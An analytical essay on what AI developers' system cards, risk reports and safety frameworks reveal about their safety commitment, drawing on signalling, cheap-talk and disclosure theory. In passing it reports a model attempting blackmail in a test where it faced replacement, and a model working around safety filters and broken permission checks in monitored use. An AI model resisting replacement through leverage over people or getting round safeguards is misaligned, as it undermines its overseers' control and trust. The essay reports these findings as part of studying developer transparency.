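# Reading an AI Developer's Intentions from What It Chooses to Disclose

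## The documents AI developers publish and the inferences readers draw

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish documents describing what a model can do, how they tested it and what they did to limit the harm it might cause. The practice began voluntarily, but laws in the European Union and California now require some of it. Customers, journalists, regulators and safety researchers read the documents to learn about the model, and many also read them to learn about the company. To these readers, a missing test result suggests carelessness or concealment, and a long, frank chapter on risks suggests that the company takes them seriously. Whether these inferences are sound depends on what the documents are, who writes them, and how often a company with different priorities would have published the same thing.

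Most of the information appears in five kinds of document, which developers don't name consistently. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind often uses the name "model card" for documents with much of the safety content of a system card. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve a similar purpose.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | What it normally contains |
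|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The developer's researchers | Around a model's release | Architecture, training, scores on standard tests |
| Model card | The team behind the model | With the model | Intended uses, test results, limits |
| System card | Staff from across the company, with some results from outside testers | With a release or major update | Safety tests, safeguards, remaining risks, the case for release |
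| Risk report | In-house risk experts, with executive approval | Every three to six months at Anthropic | The risks of all the company's models taken together |
| Safety framework | Senior management and safety staff | At any time, with later revisions | Dangerous capabilities to test for, and planned responses |

### From a two-page card to a 319-page one

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, out of concern that models make more errors for some people than for others. They noted that the faults of commercial systems had come to light only after people were using them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. They proposed that each released model come with a record of one or two pages, divided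 into nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might change the model's performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that developers publish a card with each model to guide people choosing or affected by it. The most important part of the card was the test results, which developers were to break down by group. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the results showed that when the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. A buyer could see that before using it. Developers were also to explain why they had chosen particular metrics and test datasets, and to describe the ethical questions they had weighed while building the model.

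The original model card proposal allowed developers to leave information out. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and did not ask them to reveal proprietary techniques. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and thought it unlikely that any standard format would soon prevent cards from misleading readers, deliberately or not. They recommended outside audits as a complement to the cards.

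A reader can learn little about a product that runs on several models from a card for just one of them. Meta introduced system cards in 2022, with an early example that explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. The reasoning, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), was that risk arises in the whole system, including the data and the product. OpenAI then used the name for something closer to a safety report. Its 2023 card for GPT-4 covered false statements, harmful content, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. According to Samadi, more than fifty experts helped test the model, and OpenAI warned that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

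The cards then grew longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and Anthropic published a list of corrections two days later. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to all users and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the card's length at 319 pages, and its writer, who regularly reads such documents, admits to skipping parts. *Model Cards*, Free Systems' index of 28 cards from nine developers, lists OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words.

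Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has chapters on catastrophic risk, hacking ability, harmful requests, the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers want), the model's own possible welfare, and general ability. It runs to more than 200 pages, of which less than one covers training data and methods. Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The modern card therefore includes much more about tests and safeguards than earlier cards did, but hardly any more about training, which Mitchell and colleagues already expected companies to withhold.

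Safety frameworks developed alongside system cards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and twelve companies had one after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. They differ in their danger thresholds, how often they require tests and how much developers promise to do when a model crosses a threshold. A system card then reports where a particular model falls relative to these thresholds. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

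Of the documents AI developers publish, a safety framework comes closest to a statement of intent because it sets out what the company plans to do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, but it is a poor forecast. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly use them to predict a company's decisions or determine afterwards whether the company had kept them.

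The risk report is the newest of the five. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its current policy, lists what it adds to a system card: it covers safeguards and security as well as the models, includes every model, even those that only staff use, and gives an overall verdict on each category of risk. The verdicts in February 2026 ranged from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomed the added transparency but observed that the reports still rely largely on the company's own word.

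### The model, the safeguards and the company

Readers use these documents to answer questions that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest to settle is what a model can do, because other people can measure it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that uses images, where human experts averaged 0.221. An outsider with the test and sufficient access to the model could repeat the measurement. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets a reader tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

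The developer's safety measures are harder to check. Outsiders can test the filters on a public product by attacking them, but they cannot observe how a company monitors its own staff's use of a model. Anthropic reports that, through such monitoring, it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The disclosure is unflattering, which gives it some credibility, but the figure's accuracy depends on a monitoring system that readers cannot inspect. Anthropic also states that it ran most of the card's evaluations in-house.

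No card measures what its developer wants. Readers have to infer it from which tests the company ran, which results it put in the summary, and what it left out, and they do so readily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 card, headed one part "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". That threat model concerns AI that automates research, so the dispute is about what Anthropic's model can do, but the heading turns it into a charge of bad faith.

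There is some evidence that documentation carries information about the company behind it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted safety-related words in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models whose trained parameters anyone can obtain. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in those counts, but the counts differed considerably by developer. Cards from Meta and Google had many such words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

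Word counts are a crude measure, and a developer's usual style doesn't establish its motives. Sparse model cards could come from indifference, a small documentation team or a different idea of what a card is for. The same caution applies to emphasis. In a comparison of documents from late 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that Meta's for Llama 4 stressed its environmental footprint, among other things, and that OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations. This difference is not enough to conclude that Meta worries more about environmental impact than OpenAI does.

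### What intention means for a company

A person who intends something has an aim and acts on it, but a company has many people with different aims, and many of those people work on a system card. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its safety framework, describes how a risk report is written and approved. Subject experts assess the risks and write a draft, colleagues look for weak points, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. The company may redact passages to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or protect someone's privacy. An entire appendix, including its title, is missing from the February report.

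System cards also have a commercial and legal context. The card for Fable 5.1 refers to a separate compliance document for Californian and European law. Cards are also released alongside advertising. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the version Mowshowitz reviewed, lists prices and engineering feats alongside its section on safety and alignment. Samadi lists the readers a single card must serve, from users and enterprise customers to policymakers, journalists and safety researchers.

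A card may omit a test that earlier cards included because a safety researcher thought it uninformative, a lawyer worried about liability, a product manager wanted to protect a trade secret, or someone in marketing feared a bad headline. The omission looks the same in each case. Asking what "the company" meant by it assumes a single purpose, when there may have been several, or none that anyone put into words.

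Companies can be said to intend some things, because they have procedures for making decisions and someone approves the results. Once the chief executive has approved a document, its omissions are ones the company was willing to accept, whatever the drafters wanted. Readers can therefore ask about a developer's safety posture, meaning the priority it gives to safety when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or secrecy. Posture is a pattern in what a company does under pressure, so readers can look for it without tracing it to a single person. It can also vary from one risk to another. A developer can spend heavily on guarding against biological weapons and give much less thought to, for example, the emotional dependence of its users.

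Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that work on safety goals is sometimes "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It also separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. A reader who mistook the recommendations for plans would overestimate what the company has committed to. A statement made when safety required no sacrifice also reveals little about a developer's intentions, which is why economists who study signals look first at what the sender gives up to send them.

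### How far an omission should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new observation should change a reader's belief in a hypothesis. The reader multiplies the starting odds that the hypothesis is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, however striking the observation felt.

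In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 100 developers are careful and 50 are careless, so the prior probability that any one of them is careful is 0.5. Careful developers leave a certain safety test out of their cards 20% of the time, and careless ones 50%. Ten careful developers and 25 careless ones therefore omit it. For a reader who finds the test missing, the probability that the developer is careful drops from 0.5 to 10/35, or about 0.29. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4.

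If secrecy is the norm instead, careful developers might omit the test 80% of the time and careless ones 90%. Then 40 of the 50 careful developers and 45 of the 50 careless ones omit it, so the probability that a developer who omits the test is careful falls only to 40/85, or about 0.47. The same omission is weaker evidence of carelessness than in the previous case because it is more common among careful developers.

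Publishing the test is slightly stronger evidence that a developer is careful when few developers publish it, although silence then loses most of its value as evidence. In the open industry, 40 careful and 25 careless developers publish the test, so a reader who sees it should raise the probability that its developer is careful to about 0.62. In the secretive industry, only ten careful and five careless developers publish it, and the probability rises to about 0.67. Model cards are near the opposite extreme, where everybody publishes. Chae and colleagues found some form of card for 498 of their 500 models, so the mere existence of one can tell a reader almost nothing about who is careful.

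The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial confidence in the developer. A reader who was 90% sure that a developer was careful, and who accepts the rates for the open industry, should still be 78% sure after noticing the omission, while the reader who began at 50% should now be 29% sure. The two can still disagree about the company without either having misjudged the evidence.

Several omissions are harder to interpret than one because they may share a cause. If three tests are missing and the omissions are independent, the ratio of 0.4 applies three times and the probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. If one lawyer's ruling removed all three, they count as a single piece of evidence and the probability should fall only to about 0.29. An outside reader may be unable to tell which happened, so a long list of gaps in a card will often seem more damning than it is.

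The weakest part of any real calculation is the estimate of how often careful and careless developers omit a test. Making that estimate requires first knowing which developers are careful. Judging this from the published documents would be circular, so it requires other evidence, such as what a developer did when safety was expensive.

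## What makes a disclosure costly enough to believe

Economists' standard account of how an action can reveal a hidden quality comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Spence considered an employer who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. He argued that education is informative only if unproductive people have to spend more money, time or effort to get it than productive people do. Otherwise, if everyone had to spend the same, they would all choose the same amount of education, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

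In Spence's example, less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker one half. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would have 0.5 left after paying for it, and so does better to skip it and earn 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, and so does better to get it. The employer is therefore right to believe that educated workers produce more, even though education in the example teaches nothing useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would also separate the two groups, but a higher one costs the more productive workers more.

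Readers want to know how much an AI developer cares about safety, a hidden quality that signalling theorists would call the developer's type. A disclosure is a costly signal of that type if publishing it costs careless developers more than careful ones. If safety reports worked as education does in Spence's example, a report could identify careful developers without making any model safer. How long and detailed a report had to be to count as proof would also depend partly on what readers had come to expect.

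### The same report at two prices

Suppose that some developers are careful and others careless, and that a reputation for care is worth 10 to either type if readers are certain of it. A developer that publishes no safety report looks careless and gets nothing. A thorough report costs a careful developer 4 and a careless one 14. Publishing therefore leaves a careful developer 6 better off, but would leave a careless one 4 worse off, so only the careful publish. Economists say that the two types separate, meaning that readers can tell them apart by what they do.

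Now suppose the report costs a careless developer 6 instead of 14. If readers took every report as proof of care, a careless developer would gain 4 by publishing one, so careless developers publish too. Readers who realise this go back to assuming that any given developer has an 80% chance of being careful, which makes a report worth 8. Publishing still leaves a careful developer 4 better off than staying silent, and a careless one 2 better off. The two types therefore pool, meaning that they act alike, and readers can't tell from a report which type published it, even though it costs careless developers 50% more than careful ones. A report separates the types only if it costs a careless developer more than a reputation for care is worth.

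In some cases, only some careless developers publish. If only half of developers were careful and all of them published, a report would be worth 5, less than the 6 that a careless developer pays. Some careless developers would then stop publishing, and the share of them still publishing would settle at two thirds. A report would then raise a reader's probability that its publisher is careful from 50% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

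### Why the costs might differ

A careful developer has probably already run most of the tests to guide its own decisions and only has to write them up, while a careless one would have to run them first, which takes experts and time. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, which collects reporting on AI companies, says the evaluation of GPT-4 took more than six months. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI later gave testers a few days for work that had once taken weeks or months.

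This difference in effort helps readers only if they can distinguish a report based on months of testing from one based on days. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock (2023) calls this problem fakeability, meaning how easy it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. Rosenstock lists it among the properties to check in any sign that a developer's work benefits society. Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, which suggests that safety reports are fairly easy to fake in this sense. They have probably become easier to fake. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investment, starts from the observation that generative AI makes it much easier to produce the materials that employers and investors use to judge people. A developer can use the same tools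 to produce a long, professional-looking safety report, so length is weaker evidence of effort than it was when Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card.

Publishing bad results hurts a developer in a different way. If careless developers' models fail more tests, an honest report should embarrass careless developers more. But a developer can only publish the failures it finds, and careful developers look harder. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 would attempt blackmail in a contrived test where it faced replacement and had access to compromising material. The commentary *Claude 4 You* describes public anger at Anthropic over findings of this kind, and adds that OpenAI's o3 would do the same with far less provocation. A developer that had never run the test would have had no result to report and so would have avoided the anger. In such cases candour hurts careful developers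 more than careless ones, which is the reverse of Spence's condition.

Developers can also make a disclosure less embarrassing by playing it down. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, found that the card reported declines in safety but gave them little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline.

Delaying a launch costs any developer sales. A careful developer values the extra time to find and fix faults, so it loses less overall, and the delay may meet the condition for a costly signal. However, a company also loses little by delaying if it has little to sell or cannot yet serve many customers. Outsiders also seldom know when a company would otherwise have launched, so they may not notice a delay unless the company tells them.

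Competition can also make a signal too costly for the developers it is meant to identify. Rosenstock warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with commercial success. In the example above, if competition from fast-moving rivals raised the cost of a thorough report to 11 for a careful developer, careful developers would stay silent too, and readers who took silence for carelessness would be wrong about 80 developers in 100.

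In Spence's job market, employers find out after hiring how productive each worker is, so mistaken beliefs about what education indicates don't last. Readers of safety reports get much less feedback, because a careless developer may go years without a serious accident. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. AI developers are few and publish often, so they can build one, which gives them a reason to be accurate as long as readers eventually discover inaccuracies.

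### Cheap talk and evidence the sender cannot control

Much of what companies publish about safety costs almost nothing to write. A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it proves false. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's, and shows that the sender will in effect report only the range in which the truth lies.

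To illustrate their result with numbers, suppose that a model's risk can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that only the developer knows it. A regulator wants restrictions that match the risk exactly, and the developer wants them 0.1 looser. If the regulator believed precise figures, the developer would understate them. But the regulator can believe a report of "low" for any risk below 0.7 and "high" for any risk above it. It then sets restrictions to match the average risk in the reported range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model has a risk of exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Developers with lower risks prefer 0.35 and those with higher risks prefer 0.85, so they tell the truth as well. If the developer wanted restrictions looser by 0.25 or more, the regulator could learn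 nothing from its reports.

The verdicts in Anthropic's risk report, such as "very low", are broad categories of this sort, though a candid company would also use them when the science is uncertain. Claims about how much a company values safety are less useful. Careful and careless developers both want to be thought careful, so both will make such claims, and readers can't use them to tell the two apart. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Legal penalties for false statements put many company documents somewhere between the two.

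Readers can also look for evidence that the developer does not control. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished "signals" from "indices" in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. Signals are statements and actions whose meaning rests on an understanding between sender and receiver. Indices are evidence that receivers trust because they think the sender cannot easily manipulate it. Spence borrowed the terms and narrowed "index" to attributes that an applicant cannot choose to change, such as age.

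A system card is a signal in Jervis's sense. How easily outsiders can get a released model to give dangerous help is closer to an index, because the developer cannot change the result by describing it differently. Indices become less reliable once senders know that people are watching those indices. For example, a developer that learns which attacks outsiders use can block those attacks and leave others open. Rosenstock points out that others may interpret any visible action by a company, whether or not the company meant to communicate anything, so a misleading signal is not necessarily deceitful.

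### Four ways to pay for a promise

Spence's applicants pay before the employer decides, and can't get the money back. Governments have more options for making others believe a threat or promise, and Fearon (1997) described two in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A government can sink costs by spending money at once, for example to mobilise troops, or tie its hands by committing itself so publicly that voters will punish it for backing down.

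Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classified costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether keeping its word changes that cost. Fearon had covered two of the four resulting combinations, and Quek called the other two installment costs and reducible costs. He then tested all four on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. They learned what the threat cost the country, on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how likely the country was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

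| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | None | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later | None | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | At once | Recovers some or all of the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The money a developer spends on outside experts before it publishes a system card is a sunk cost, so having spent it doesn't make later carelessness any less tempting. The spending shows only that the developer was willing to pay.

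A clear safety framework changes a developer's incentives as well as readers' beliefs. If a company promises to hold back any model above a certain danger threshold until safeguards are ready, and then releases one without them, it stands to lose the trust of customers and staff. But it has little to lose if nobody can show that it broke the promise, and a breach is hard to show when commitments are as vague as those Stelling and colleagues found.

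Anthropic's plan to publish regular risk reports creates installment costs, because its staff have to write each report whether or not anyone doubts the company. Quek points out that senders can sometimes stop incurring these costs, in which case the promise to continue needs another cost to make it believable. For Anthropic, that might be embarrassment over a missing report.

Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive in peacetime but make a war less costly if it comes. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied his scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their example is investing in more interpretable models, whose internal workings are easier to understand. A developer pays for that research at the start. If it continues to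 test its models seriously, it recovers part of the cost through cheaper testing, but it recovers much less if it loses interest in safety.

In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs made a threat more credible when the cost was low. A high cost raised credibility ratings for three of the mechanisms, but for installments the difference from a costless threat was too small to rule out chance. This is a reason to doubt that a promise of regular reports will impress readers much, even if it costs the company a good deal over the years.

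The same costless threat appeared in all four of Quek's experiments, but its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the question described the lack of cost. For three of the four mechanisms, that gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10. The participants were judging imaginary countries, but readers of company documents may be just as sensitive to wording.

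### GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* is mainly advice for governments, but one of its three case studies compares how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved around the release of their language models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers interested in the model's risks received it well. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

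OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous research preview. The company did not publish comparable safety tests for it, presumably because it ran on GPT-3.5, which other OpenAI customers were already using. ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, and some of them tried to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews. Google reportedly declared a "code red" to release AI products more aggressively (Axios, *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, 2023). OpenAI had often said that it wanted to avoid such a race.

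The paper assessed Anthropic more favorably. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a product of similar ability. The paper classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and treated the delay as evidence that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT had set off. According to the paper, Anthropic wanted to encourage responsible norms in the industry and did not expect to recover the revenue through a larger market share.

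The paper's comparison uses a different standard for each company, judging OpenAI's card largely by how people received it and Anthropic's delay by what Anthropic gave up. Spence's test would be whether a careless developer would have done the same. By that test, OpenAI deserves more credit than the paper gives it, because the months it spent evaluating GPT-4 were also a delay. However, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an assessment of the company's transparency, records that the GPT-4 technical report left out how OpenAI had built the model's training dataset, citing competition as well as safety.

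Anthropic's delay also has possible commercial explanations. A young company may wait because its product is unfinished or it lacks the computing power to serve the public. It may also prefer that a rival take the first round of criticism. Axios noted that Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientific work, after three days of attacks from scholars over its unreliable answers. These explanations do not show that Anthropic's stated reason was false, but they make the delay more likely even for a company that cared little about safety, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

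The delay did not bind Anthropic either. A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported asking the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said that it had none, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead of other models at release. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with how the signal works, since losing revenue by delaying one model creates no penalty for rushing out the next.

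In April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, though it published a 244-page system card for it. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, describes how Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners because of the model's hacking ability. This decision is easier to assess than the delay of Claude because Anthropic published its reasons and test results at the time. But Anthropic gave up less than if it had kept the model entirely to itself.

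The best-known complaint about the CSET paper came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared in October 2023. According to Futurism, which relayed a New York Times report based partly on an email, Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, drawing on the same report, adds that he tried to remove her from the board. In November, Toner and other directors dismissed him. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner said the conflict became critical after the paper, but that the directors dismissed Altman because, over years, they had come to feel they could not believe what he told them.

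Altman reportedly objected to the damage the paper might do, which has no bearing on whether its analysis was right. Toner's position is harder to weigh. A director who publicly compares her company unfavourably with a rival risks her seat, and by Spence's reasoning that risk is evidence that she meant what she wrote. But Toner's relations with Altman were poor enough to end in his dismissal, and that may have affected her judgement of OpenAI's card.

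### When the company or the prize changes

A signal that distinguishes careful developers from careless ones when it is sent may still be a poor guide to what they do years later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Unconvinced rivals might attack first. Patell and Guest find most costly signals inadequate in the hardest version of this problem, where the rivals are certain that the United States will obtain such power.

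A state's type can change, although the usual models assume that it stays fixed. Officials leave office, and those who remain may want different things once they have more power. A sincere promise from today's government is therefore weak evidence of what a later government will want.

The same is true of companies. Eight months after OpenAI published the GPT-4 card, its board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. By December, different people were responsible for overseeing whatever priorities the card had revealed in March. Anthropic kept its leadership but changed its policy. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a news summary, describes the February 2026 version as essentially allowing the company to release models it had classified as dangerous if competitors had already released comparably risky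 ones. According to the summary, Anthropic emphasised safety when it was far from the frontier and loosened its constraints once it was competing directly with OpenAI and Google.

A company can change its policy without changing its type. Suppose a company has always been willing to give up 5 for safety, but never 20. It will keep its promises when they require giving up 3 and break them when they require giving up 20, though its priorities never change. Outsiders who saw only the early years would have overestimated its commitment. It matters for predicting the company's next move whether its values changed or its promises came to require a larger sacrifice, but the public record may look the same either way.

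Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help when a state's aims change, because it gives rivals fresh evidence of those aims. Regular risk reports could provide similar evidence about a developer, as long as each contains something a less careful company would not want to publish.

The other difficulty is how much the sender might gain. A state that expected AI to give it overwhelming power, and meant to use that power aggressively, would sacrifice a great deal to keep its rivals calm in the meantime. It would sacrifice even more than a peaceful state would, because it has more to gain from reaching that position unharmed. Patell and Guest conclude that rivals cannot use sunk costs to tell the two apart, since the aggressive state will always match what the peaceful one gives up.

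The same thing can happen to the developers in the earlier example. A reputation for care is worth 10 to each of them now. Suppose it also helps attract the staff, customers and official goodwill that could later make a developer dominant. A careless developer values that prospect at a further 10. A careful one values it at 5, because it expects to give up part of the gain by pausing for safety. A careless developer would now be willing to publish the report that costs it 14, since the reputation is worth up to 20. Requiring an expense that is the same for everyone, such as a fee to outside testers, would not help either. The fee would have to exceed 20 to deter careless developers, but careful ones would not pay more than 15.

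Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could punish a state with overwhelming power for breaking its word, because its own voters might approve and other countries would have little leverage. This argument is weaker for most companies. Even a dominant company needs customers and employees and is subject to the courts, and its lead may be short. But Patell and Guest note that several American developers are explicitly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. A company that believed it was close to succeeding might see a scandal or a fine as minor.

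Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals for such cases. A state could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its commitment. An AI developer could make a similar deposit against the promises in its safety framework. The deposit would have to exceed what the developer expected to gain by breaking those promises, and the developer knows that figure much better than anyone setting the deposit.

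## What silence reveals, and when it reveals little

A developer can leave a bad test result out of a system card without stating anything false, and may hope readers will assume the result was ordinary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each considered a seller who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Both concluded that the seller will reveal everything, even about a poor product, because buyers will assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. Economists call this result unravelling, and by the same reasoning, sensible readers of a system card would assume that a missing test result was bad.

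### Why only the worst should stay silent

Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, and their scores are spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 100, the best. Each developer either publishes its true score or says nothing, and each wants readers to think its score is as high as possible. Readers might first assume that a silent developer scored 50, the average. Every developer above 50 would then do better to publish. That leaves only developers between 0 and 50 silent, so readers should lower their guess to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then publish too, which lowers the guess to 12.5, and so on until the seventh guess is below 1.

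Real developers need not go through these steps one at a time. The steps show that the process cannot stop at any score above 0. If every developer below some score T stayed silent, readers would estimate their average score as T/2, and a developer just below T could gain almost T/2 by publishing. In the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith proves the same result for any continuous spread of scores, because the average of the scores up to T is always lower than T.

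Grossman illustrated the argument with a seller whose boxes each hold from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing about the number, a customer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". A seller who promises at least six must have exactly six, because one with seven would have promised at least seven. By this reasoning, a developer that reports only that its model refused "more than 90%" of harmful requests should expect readers to assume a figure barely above 90%.

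In unravelling, developers with good scores stand out because developers with bad scores have nothing comparable to publish. Unlike Spence's signalling, this does not depend on disclosure taking more money or effort for some developers than for others.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman can do no better than to disclose everything relevant. But Milgrom pointed out that this requires a lot of the buyer, who must be able to check both the facts in the report and the claim that the salesman has reported everything he knows.

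He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A developer with ten test results and readers who will absorb three would feature its best three, and readers should assume the same about the other seven. Few people can absorb all of a modern system card, so a developer makes this kind of choice when it decides which results to put in the summary.

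The argument for unravelling therefore has four premises:

- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- Readers know that the developer has the result.
- Readers can check what the developer publishes.
- Readers draw the right conclusion from silence.

If readers can't check results, a developer that scored 10 can claim 90 as easily as one that scored 90. Readers should then ignore all the claims and assume every developer scored 50, so a developer loses nothing by staying silent. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. Safety results fall between the two because outsiders can repeat only some of the tests.

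Grossman suggested warranties in place of proof when quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to see. A carmaker that cannot prove its cars are well built can still offer to pay if they break down, and buyers should be suspicious if it offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified kinds of harm. This would work less well for rare catastrophes, because the developer might not be able to pay.

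### When publishing has a price

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia examined what happens if disclosure is expensive. The expense might come from producing and verifying the information, or it might be a proprietary cost, the harm disclosers suffer when the information helps rivals or attackers.

Suppose that publishing costs any developer the equivalent of 10 points. A developer with a score of T then gets T − 10 by publishing. If everyone below T stays silent, a silent developer gets T/2, the average of the silent group. The developer at the threshold is indifferent between the two:

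T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20.

Developers that scored below 20 stay silent, and readers correctly estimate that they average 10. A developer that scored 15 would get only 5 by publishing, so it prefers to be taken for a 10. Silence is still bad news in this example, but it no longer means the worst possible score.

In this example, the threshold is always twice the cost of publishing. At a cost of 30, everyone below 60 stays silent, and at 50 or more nobody publishes. If no developer publishes results, publication may therefore be very expensive across the industry, in which case silence reveals nothing about any one company.

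The exact figures also depend on how the scores are distributed. The Duke University teaching notes *Disclosure models* (2025) solve the problem for a bell-shaped distribution. With an average of 50, a standard deviation of 20, and the same cost of 10, their equation gives a threshold of about 27. Only about 13% of developers stay silent, compared with 20% when scores are spread evenly, because fewer have very low scores.

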